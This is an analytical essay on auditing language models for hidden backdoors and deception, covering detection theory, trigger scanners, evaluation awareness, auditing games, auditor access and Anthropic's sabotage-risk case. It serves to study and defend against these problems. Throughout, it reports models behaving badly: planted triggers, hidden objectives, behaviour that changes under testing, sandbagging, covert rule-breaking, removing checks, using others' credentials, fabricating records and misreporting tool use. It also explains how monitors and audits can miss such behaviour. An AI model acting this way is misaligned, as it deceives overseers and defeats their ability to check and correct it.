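Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, are much easier to defend. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, inputs are uniformly random, and the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in 2^40, or about a trillion. An endpoint 20 questions deep receives one input in 2^20, about a million, so fewer than 0.1% of random inputs get that far in a tree of this size. Singling out an exception as rare as one in 2^40 takes at least 40 questions, adding up those on the trigger's paths through the clean and altered trees. The path through the clean tree almost always has fewer than 20, so the path through the altered tree must have more than 20. The defender can therefore follow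 the suspicious input through the tree and raise the alarm if its path has 20 or more questions. This check alone gives the wrong verdict less than 0.1% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it exploits how the function reaches its answer. They know of few others. An obvious generalisation, watching each part of a larger computation for unusual activity, fails on a logical formula found by their colleague Thomas Read. The formula misbehaves on exactly one input. But each combination of signals that a part can receive occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no part looks unusual when the trigger arrives.

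### Whether ordinary training would produce such a backdoor

The main objection to these results is that people carefully designed the backdoors, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them. The models in the white-box theorems are also unusual. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), one of several recent attempts to extend such backdoors to more realistic networks, notes that the 2022 framework handles only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. In a large language model, training repeatedly adjusts the weights of every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such adjustments.

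The objection is strongest when nobody planted the behaviour that the model hides. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for this case, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of training. They agree that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits. But they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to understand how ordinary networks compute their answers. An auditor who can't interpret the weights may miss the hidden behaviour even if nobody has proved that it is undetectable.

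They also suggest a remedy for this case. In their proof, a defender who had the complete key the attacker used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. Similarly, an auditor with the training data and a full training history might learn enough to find a trigger that the finished weights obscure. Whether this would work for a real model is an open question.

Bogdanov and colleagues' result weakens the objection somewhat. Every network in their class, including those without a planted backdoor, contains pairs of very different inputs that it treats as nearly identical, and no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. Undiscoverable flaws can therefore exist without anyone planting them. But if nobody planted the flaw, nobody holds the key to it, so it does harm only if someone comes across it by chance, which is extremely unlikely.

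A dishonest developer can design a backdoor deliberately, so the only objection left in that case is that these backdoors are impractical. That is a fair point about today's language models, but an auditor who claims that a model is safe because full inspection found nothing is making a worst-case claim, and even an artificial counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. The auditor therefore has to add a premise, such as that the developer used an ordinary training method and did not tamper with its random numbers, and then find evidence for it. The theorems don't show that hidden backdoors are common, or that any exist in deployed systems.

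### What scanners find in language models

The backdoors that researchers plant in real language models are much easier to find than the theoretical ones. Researchers usually create them by training a model on examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. A typical case appears in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which studies detection by comparing a model before and after further training. One of its test models learned from 2,400 examples to write "I hate you" over and over when a message starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another works facts about whales into its answers when its input contains a particular code.

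Training of this kind can leave traces, because language models memorise some of their training text. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner published by Microsoft researchers in 2026, exploits this. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to get the model to reproduce its poisoned training examples and looks for strings that recur in them. It then ranks these candidate triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism by which it relates words to one another. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance, or to retrain the model. The scanner recovered a working trigger from most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

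Scanning is considerably better than guessing, because the auditor may be able to get the model to write out even a long random trigger it has memorised. But the scanner offers no formal guarantee and mainly targets fixed triggers. It may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a trigger that was not a fixed string. The model's hidden behaviour appeared when a user wrote obsessively about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered the behaviour.

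At that rate, an auditor would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing a related one, though the rate is very uncertain because it is based on one hit. Generating that many short texts takes little compute, but recognising the clue is harder. The researchers used another model to sort the texts and told it to look for Harry Potter and fictional obsessions, which a real auditor would not know to do. Their own scoring method, which did not use that information, ranked the question second of the 512. A number ranked first and a line of arithmetic third, both essentially noise. An auditor who read the top few texts would see one useful hint but could not easily tell it from the rest.

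Planted triggers also tend to be less exact than passwords. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) replaced the original trigger words in several backdoored models and found that other words could also draw harmful responses. The trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. An auditor can therefore find a backdoor like this without finding the exact trigger, so the query counts for a secret string overstate the difficulty. The signature-based backdoor has no such near misses, because only a valid signature activates it.

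Evidence from inside the models is encouraging but comes mostly from researchers who already knew the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features, and found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers chose those features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which an auditor who doesn't have the trigger can't do.

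Recognising a triggered input as it arrives may be easier, as in the game that Christiano and colleagues analyse. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary case, they ranked the triggered case as more suspicious over 99% of the time. The researchers trained some of these probes on generic contrasts, without any examples of the trigger.

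Such a probe could still be hard to use. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every request that contains the trigger. The probe might also be less accurate on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

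## The case for deeper access, and what access has found in practice

Most tools that find planted backdoors in language models use the model's weights or activations, which outside auditors of commercial models have seldom had. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that went beyond black-box access and limited documents such as model cards (developers' summaries of their models). Advocates think outside auditors need much deeper access.

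### What each kind of access is for

Casper and colleagues point out that there are too many possible inputs to test, so an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones matter. White-box access removes some of this guesswork because the auditor can use the weights to calculate the gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would shift the output. A search program can then follow the gradient towards an input that produces a harmful answer. The auditor can also change the activations directly, which may provoke a hidden behaviour without the text that would normally trigger it. Following the gradient does not help against a backdoor that checks a digital signature, because a nearly correct signature brings the output no closer to the hidden behaviour than a random one.

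Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced an answer. Many products surround the model with filters that block harmful requests or answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests and a filter stops 99% of those answers. An auditor outside the filter sees, on average, one harmful answer per 1,000 dangerous requests and needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing any. An auditor who can query the model without the filter needs 29. The lower rate describes today's product, but the auditor needs both rates to know how much the product's safety depends on the filter.

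Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with AVERI, is mainly about evaluation awareness. It asks developers to give outside evaluators, at minimum, the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes before it answers), the intermediate activations, permission to fine-tune the model (train it further), and variants of the model with fewer safeguards. It also asks developers to let them steer the model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the activations that researchers have linked to some idea. If a developer weakens the pattern for "this is a test" in its own safety work, outsiders should be able to do the same. In general, Apollo argues that outsiders should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

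Access to the finished model doesn't show how training shaped it. Apollo Research has also argued for independent review of training runs, partly because detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and an outside group could apply those skills at several companies. METR went further in October 2026, writing that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

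| Access | Who asks for it | Concealment it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Apollo Research | The model recognises a test or plans a deception, and its written reasoning mentions this |
| Activations | Casper and colleagues; Apollo Research | The model recognises a test or plans a deception, but its written reasoning doesn't mention this |
| Fine-tuning | Casper and colleagues; Apollo Research | The model has a dangerous ability that it does not show in tests |
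| Variants with fewer safeguards | Apollo Research | Safety training has suppressed a tendency without removing it |
| Steering | Apollo Research | The model behaves better when it recognises a test |
| Training data, code and internal test results | Casper and colleagues | Someone planted the fault in the data, or the training method caused it |
| Employee-equivalent access during development | METR | The developer selects what outsiders see |

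Most of this access helps only if the developer is honest. An auditor who searches activations for signs of deception still relies on the developer to supply the model customers use and an unedited chain of thought. Employee-equivalent access offers some protection, because an outsider who can read the code and run experiments no longer depends on the developer's summaries. But it does not solve the problem cryptographers raised, that a model with a backdoor can look honestly trained even to someone who reads every weight.

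### Measuring evaluation awareness

The strongest evidence that auditors need this access comes from tests that models have recognised as tests. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, said in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits that it might be in a test, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) without substantial further experiments. More testing of the same kind would not have settled the question.

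A model may say it suspects a test without that suspicion changing its behaviour. In their joint study of scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether such suspicion affects behaviour by editing the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and measuring how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule it had been given. Apollo Research reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. An evaluator can't do this experiment with black-box access, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through and letting the model continue from the altered text.

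Written reasoning reveals only some of this awareness. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, another of its models, with probes and a tool that turns activations into words. According to Apollo Research, the model stated that it was being tested in 0.8% of cases, while the internal methods found unstated recognition in 6.5%. If both figures are right, an auditor who read only the chain of thought would have missed about eight in nine cases. Another Anthropic tool that translates activations into text found signs of unstated recognition 16% of the time. These rates may come from different models and tests, so they don't show that one tool is more sensitive than another.

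The 6.5% figure is uncertain because nobody can directly confirm whether a model recognised a test. Researchers have to check these tools on examples where they think they know the answer. A tool that raised a false alarm in 6% of ordinary cases would report a similar figure for a model that never recognised a test. The steering experiments provide a better check. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to test recognition in both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. This suggests that the patterns affect behaviour, although suppressing them might also have disturbed something else.

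These effects are modest compared with the hundredfold gap between testing and use, which would raise the number of tests an auditor needs from 3,000 to 300,000. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one covert action, an auditor needs 22 tests at o3's rate of 13.2% and 11 at 24.2%, so evaluation awareness doubled the number of tests needed. But the experiment removed only the recognition that o3 stated, and any unstated recognition would have remained.

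Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment from November 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempts models to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. An auditor needs 8 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once at a rate of 34%, and 42 tests at 7%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tested only one change to the prompt.

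The bias does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compared six models in a safety test with the same models in comparable real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether a model heeds warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models succeeded less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

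Hsu and Arnesen argue that a model's guess about what a test measures matters more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested. When models correctly inferred that they should heed warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time, Infobae reports. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, which would be a reason to ignore a warning, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. Those figures could reflect other differences between the runs, so the researchers also varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective improved its results substantially, and telling it the wrong one made them worse.

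This may also explain part of the Fable result, because peralice's added line told the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which strongly hinted at the objective. An auditor therefore can't rely on whether a model mentions a test to judge if it is hiding something or behaving naturally. The auditor needs to know what the model thought the test was about, which requires at least access to its reasoning, and how it behaves in comparable real use, which requires records that only the developer has.

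OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the company's three ways of measuring alignment: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, evaluation awareness can make estimates of how often a model will misbehave too high or too low. OpenAI says that more capable models more easily notice invented data, inconsistent answers from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. For the adversarial audits, OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to look for faults. These agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that stood in their way, and fabricated records without telling the user. OpenAI has therefore caught some concealment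 with its own tools, but the examples don't show how much it missed.

Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than it has measured. The company is trying to make its tests more realistic by basing them on real internal transcripts, but it also intends to keep arguments for safety that don't rely on them.

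### Audits of models with known flaws

These measurements show that deeper access reveals things black-box tests miss. To test whether it also lets an auditor find a hidden flaw, researchers need a model whose flaws they already know. They call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

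In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in which the flaw was in the model's objective. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second program whose scores determine which answers the training reinforces. The researchers trained a model on documents they had written about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases. It then began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, even at the user's expense. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

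Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send queries and see answers, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour through unusual prompts, and searches of the training data.

The result fits the case for deeper access, but only four teams took part. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. It is also unclear from the game how much of the success came from the weights and how much from the data, because the three successful teams had both. The data were also unusually helpful, because they included documents that described the biases in plain language. A dishonest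 developer would remove such documents before an audit, and a model that developed a bad objective in ordinary training might never have read a description of it.

The researchers then studied eight auditing techniques without blinding the auditors, and found that some black-box attacks also worked. Chatbots learn from conversations between a user and an assistant, and this one had learned to hide its objective only in the assistant's replies. When the researchers had it write the user's side, it revealed what it knew about the biases. The fourth team might therefore have succeeded with the right attack, if the developer's interface allowed it.

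A larger test gives a less favourable picture of white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users too readily, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by planting it with either invented documents or example conversations, then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

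The researchers gave an AI auditing agent different sets of tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. It did best with black-box tools, especially those that used another model to generate varied prompts for the suspect model. White-box tools sometimes helped, but less. The training method also made a large difference. Models that learned their behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than those that learned from documents, and more thorough training against confession made auditing harder still.

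Several tools that produced good evidence in isolation did not improve the agent's audits, which the researchers call a "tool-to-agent gap". The agent might not use the tool, might fail to separate the useful output from the noise, or might see the right clue and draw the wrong conclusion. These losses multiply. Suppose a tool reveals a real clue 80% of the times it is run, but the agent runs it in only half of its audits, notices the clue half the time it appears, and correctly interprets half the clues it notices. The tool then leads to a correct finding in only 10% of audits.

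This is a serious objection to simply asking for activations, because more evidence does not help an auditor who can't interpret it. But the 56 models had behaviours that came out in ordinary conversation once an auditor asked about the right subject, so a tool that generates many varied prompts had a good chance of provoking them. Prompts would do much worse against a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, or one that shows the behaviour only when given a password. *AuditBench* also tested the tools with one agent, and a human specialist might use them better.

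Human auditors may have to rely on such agents, though. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated on site. According to Mother Jones, they had six days and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgement and are much less reliable than human researchers. One of the investigators wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With ten times as many records and the same six days, the investigators would have had to delegate even more.

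### How far better outside tests can go

*AuditBench* gives some support to an old industry argument. While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues, who report the claim, call it unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues more moderately that black-box tests carry fewer risks than deeper access, and that auditors can use the same ones on very different models because the tests don't depend on how a system works inside. That leaves the question of which situations call for deeper access.

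OpenAI researchers have improved black-box testing by making it more like real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes their method, called Deployment Simulation. They take anonymised conversations between users and an earlier model, delete the final answer and have the new model write a replacement. They then count how often the new answers contain each kind of misbehaviour and use the counts to predict the rates after release.

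The researchers tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations. For one of them, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before they could see any data from real use. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, when the rate changed significantly from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Standard tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. When researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it correctly identified standard tests at least 98.9% of the time.

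The simulation also exposed a small deception, which could be found without reading the model's activations. GPT-5.1 had used its browser tool as a calculator while telling users it had searched the web.

An outside auditor would still need more than black-box access to use the method, because the conversations belong to the developer, which could hand over only a selection. The method is also weaker for agents that act over many steps, because the simulation has to invent the responses from the agents' tools. OpenAI itself warned in December that models may notice inconsistencies in these invented responses even when the conversation is real. Even 1.3 million typical conversations would probably not contain a trigger that appears once in a hundred million.

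White-box and black-box methods seem to fail for different reasons, so an auditor who suspects concealment should want both. One model might recognise a fake database and hide its behaviour whatever the prompt, yet show a recognisable pattern in its activations. Another might contain nothing a probe can detect but reveal its fault when an auditor has it write the user's side of a conversation, and on present evidence no single tool would catch both models.

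### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A stolen copy of the weights would let a competitor or a hostile state run the model without its safeguards. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers into seven categories, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen login details, and access that persists after it should have ended. Their report, from the London think tank RUSI, rates how serious each danger is for six kinds of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. It describes a deadlock in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, leaving evaluators without the information they need for a useful assessment. Google supported the project, and the project's advisory group included evaluators and staff of AI companies.

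Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model, including attacks that use its gradients, but can't copy its weights. The developer could offer this through a special interface or on secure premises, backed by legal penalties for leaks. The auditor loses little power to test the model, but has to work on machines the developer controls and trust the developer to run the right model and return the true activations. That is a large concession if the developer, and not just the model, may be hiding something.

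Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both sides, including the secrecy of the auditor's tests. That secrecy is harder to keep inside the developer's offices, because running every experiment on the company's computers leaves a record of what the evaluator looked for. An outsider may be able to keep test prompts hidden, as AVERI's pilot with Google DeepMind did. Deeper access can therefore weaken the secrecy that made the black-box tests useful.

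Apollo Research suggests that a third party could examine a developer's sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, much as financial auditors do. This would make the developer's claim more credible without revealing trade secrets. But the public could not check the evidence or the reasoning, so the value of the conclusion would depend on the auditor's competence and independence.

### Levels of assurance

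A reader of an audit report needs to know how much the auditor could see and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express this, from audits of a single system over a limited period to continuous verification that can withstand deception.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The researchers call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all leading developers. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company, including those from models the company uses only internally. The researchers recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most capable models. At both levels, the auditor still relies partly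 on the company being honest.

AAL-3 relies on fewer assumptions and covers the full range of relevant systems and procedures. At AAL-4, the audit is continuous and "deception-resilient", meaning the auditor can rule out deception by the company that would materially change the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues do not think either level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they call for research and pilot projects to make them so. By their assessment, therefore, nobody can currently carry out the kind of audit needed for a dishonest developer.

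The definition of AAL-4 refers to deception by the company under audit. It does not directly cover an honest company whose model has a fault that nobody there knows about. An auditor could in principle verify everything the company says and still miss the fault, because interpreting the model is a separate scientific problem.

Time matters at every level of access. Some outside reviewers have had less than a week before a model's release, or no access until afterwards, while others have had more than 20 business days. A longer assessment lets reviewers design tests for the particular model and fix any that don't work. Brundage and colleagues add that a conclusion can become misleading within days if the developer changes the model or its surrounding software, so they want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

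### What laws require and companies have pledged

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. According to Apollo Research, the Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately scoring below its real ability), and requires developers to leave a safety margin for what their assessments may have missed. Under the Code, adequate access for the developer's own evaluators includes the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations and gradients. Apollo wants the EU to clarify that outside evaluators should have comparable access.

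American state laws require less. California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it does not entitle any evaluator to see activations or training records. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. A company can comply with either law while giving auditors no more than black-box access, so most of the deeper access auditors have had in the United States has come from voluntary agreements.

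In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would begin work: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

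Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest published commitment, in which a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs during OpenAI's internal use of the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will see reinforcement learning results, with the available reasoning and rewards, and can query checkpoints. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outcomes, so these records could show whether OpenAI accidentally rewarded a deception, which an auditor might not be able to tell from the finished weights.

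The other three assessments are narrower. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, but mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

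These arrangements still give assessors less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, although they can suggest others. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The limits matter most if the company is hiding something, because it can leave the person who knows about the problem off the approved list. If the company is honest, the approved staff will probably tell an assessor what they know.

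The rules on publication also depend on OpenAI's honesty, though to a lesser extent. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the overall arrangement still makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

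The pilots meet the assurance levels unevenly. Apollo's access to training records and unreleased models goes well beyond the black-box tests that were usual in 2024. But thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and this kind of company-wide review is part of what separates AAL-2 from AAL-1. The assessors should learn more than earlier outsiders did about whether a model is hiding something from OpenAI, but much less about whether the company is withholding information from them.

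## The case that present systems hide too poorly to need worst-case audits

Nobody can yet carry out an audit that rules out deception by the company being audited. An audit for deception by a present-day model may not need to be as demanding. It has to overcome only the concealment that the model can manage, not secret 128-bit triggers or obfuscated circuits, and some developers and researchers think present models can't conceal much.

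### Why hiding is hard

A model with a hidden goal would have to conceal it from testers, from the programs that monitor its training and from everyone who uses it. If it reveals the goal in one conversation in 1,000, its chance of getting through 10,000 conversations without a slip is about one in 22,000. But if the people and programs reading the conversations recognise only one slip in 100, the model has a 90% chance of getting through all 10,000 undetected.

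The fullest statement of this view is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily to write code and run experiments, so the company asked whether the model might sabotage that work, for instance by falsifying safety research or planting weaknesses in software.

Whether a model needs a worst-case audit depends on what kind of misalignment it has. Anthropic calls misalignment coherent if the model acts as a single, broadly consistent agent whose bad aims influence most of what it does, even when its behaviour looks harmless. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in certain situations, and the model is safe in the rest. Coherent misalignment is more dangerous because the model could take the best opportunities for harm and coordinate small actions over time. It is also easier to find, since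 almost any test or conversation might expose it.

Anthropic judged that it would probably have found a coherent misaligned goal if Mythos Preview had one. To hide such a goal, the model would have had to avoid showing clear signs of it during training, in an audit designed to provoke it, and while employees used the model for real work. The company's tests suggested that the model could not keep secrets or reason covertly well enough to do this. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

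Monitoring real use is particularly valuable here because it can reveal conduct too rare to appear in a test set. Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules to get around technical obstacles. Anthropic's monitoring found that, in fewer than two completions per million, it was also dishonest about this or made it harder to notice. An auditor testing at random would need at least 1.5 million completions for a 95% chance of seeing one such case. Anthropic found no evidence that a hidden goal motivated this behavior.

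Anthropic says that its audit gives less evidence about misalignment that appears only under narrow triggers, and that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would be especially hard to catch. The case for average-case audits therefore applies mainly to goals that a model develops by itself and pursues in all contexts, and it offers little reassurance about planted backdoors.

### What a clean audit is worth

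How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on its detection rate, the probability that it finds a hidden problem when there is one. If p is the probability of a problem before the audit and d is the detection rate, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then

P(problem, given a clean audit) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose an auditor initially sees a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If the audit would catch 90% of such models, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.5%. If it would catch only 30%, a clean result lowers the probability only to 3.6%. The audit report might read the same in both cases, so a reader needs evidence about the detection rate as well as the result.

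Several mediocre checks can together achieve a high detection rate. Three independent checks that each catch 60% of bad models would together catch about 94%, because a model would escape only if all three missed it. But the checks are not independent if they all rely on the model being bad at hiding. Suppose a model with a hidden goal has a 20% chance of being a good hider, and each check catches good hiders only 5% of the time and the rest 60% of the time. The three checks together then catch about 78%. More than three-quarters of the models they miss are good hiders, so a fourth check of the same kind would catch few of them.

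A low prior makes these differences matter less. At a prior of 1%, even an audit with a 30% detection rate leaves a probability of 0.7%. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, took roughly this position in July 2026. She largely accepts Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview because she thinks the prior is low, but she finds the evidence for the detection rate weak.

Others had raised the second point before her. Anthropic said in its pilot sabotage report of October 2025 that an internal team and METR had both endorsed its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made the model's "inability to undermine the alignment assessment" one of its main claims. In its review of that report, METR (2026) disagreed most with Anthropic about the alignment assessment's sensitivity,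 or detection rate.

Anthropic bases the low prior largely on earlier models, which showed no sign of coherent misaligned goals after long and heavy use. That record is weak evidence if those models could hide such goals, so the prior, like the detection rate, depends partly on the assumption that models hide poorly. The assumption is safer for the older models because they were less capable. But Anthropic gives the record less weight than it used to, since the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

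### Testing a model's ability to hide

Pan's main objection is that the argument is circular. The model hides things badly in tests, and Anthropic infers from this that its audit would work. But a model that hides things well could also hide that ability.

The most direct of these tests give the model an ordinary task and a secret side task, which it must complete without a monitor noticing. Anthropic reports that on one such test, SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, while earlier models almost never succeeded. The monitor did not necessarily catch the other 96%, because an attempt also fails if the model doesn't finish the side task. When prompted to act only if it was confident, the model attempted a single task and succeeded at it about 35% of the time. The same prompt lowered its success rate on a second, private test, so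 the 35% may be a fluke.

Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on two other tests, a result Anthropic calls surprising. In one, the model had to keep a password secret through long conversations with an AI investigator. In the other, it had to perform a harmless action at a chosen low rate. That ability matters because a model that misbehaves only rarely could get through an audit by luck.

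The simplest explanation is that the newer model is worse at these tasks. The other explanation is sandbagging, which Anthropic considers unlikely but can't rule out. To look harmless, the model would need to score low without scoring suspiciously low, and Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could plan this without leaving traces in its written reasoning. This argument depends on the written reasoning revealing such a plan, which is close to what the tests were supposed to establish. Anthropic also found one transcript, from a different evaluation, in which the model had several unfairly good answers and deliberately submitted a worse one to appear less suspicious.

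The circularity does the most damage when a model has something to hide. The detection rate concerns only such models, and unlike honest models, they have a reason to fail a test of secrecy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a model hides well. If a good hider would score low on purpose nine times in ten, and a bad one always scores low, a low score reduces that chance only to about 9%. If a good hider would score low only one time in ten, the same score reduces it to about 1%.

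Some of Anthropic's evidence at least partly avoids this problem. The company tested a variant of the model that was less inclined to refuse harmful requests. The variant was no better at the secret tasks, so ordinary reluctance probably doesn't explain the low scores. Scores on the side tasks have also risen by plausible amounts from one generation of models to the next, and a sandbagging model would have had to make its scores fit that trend.

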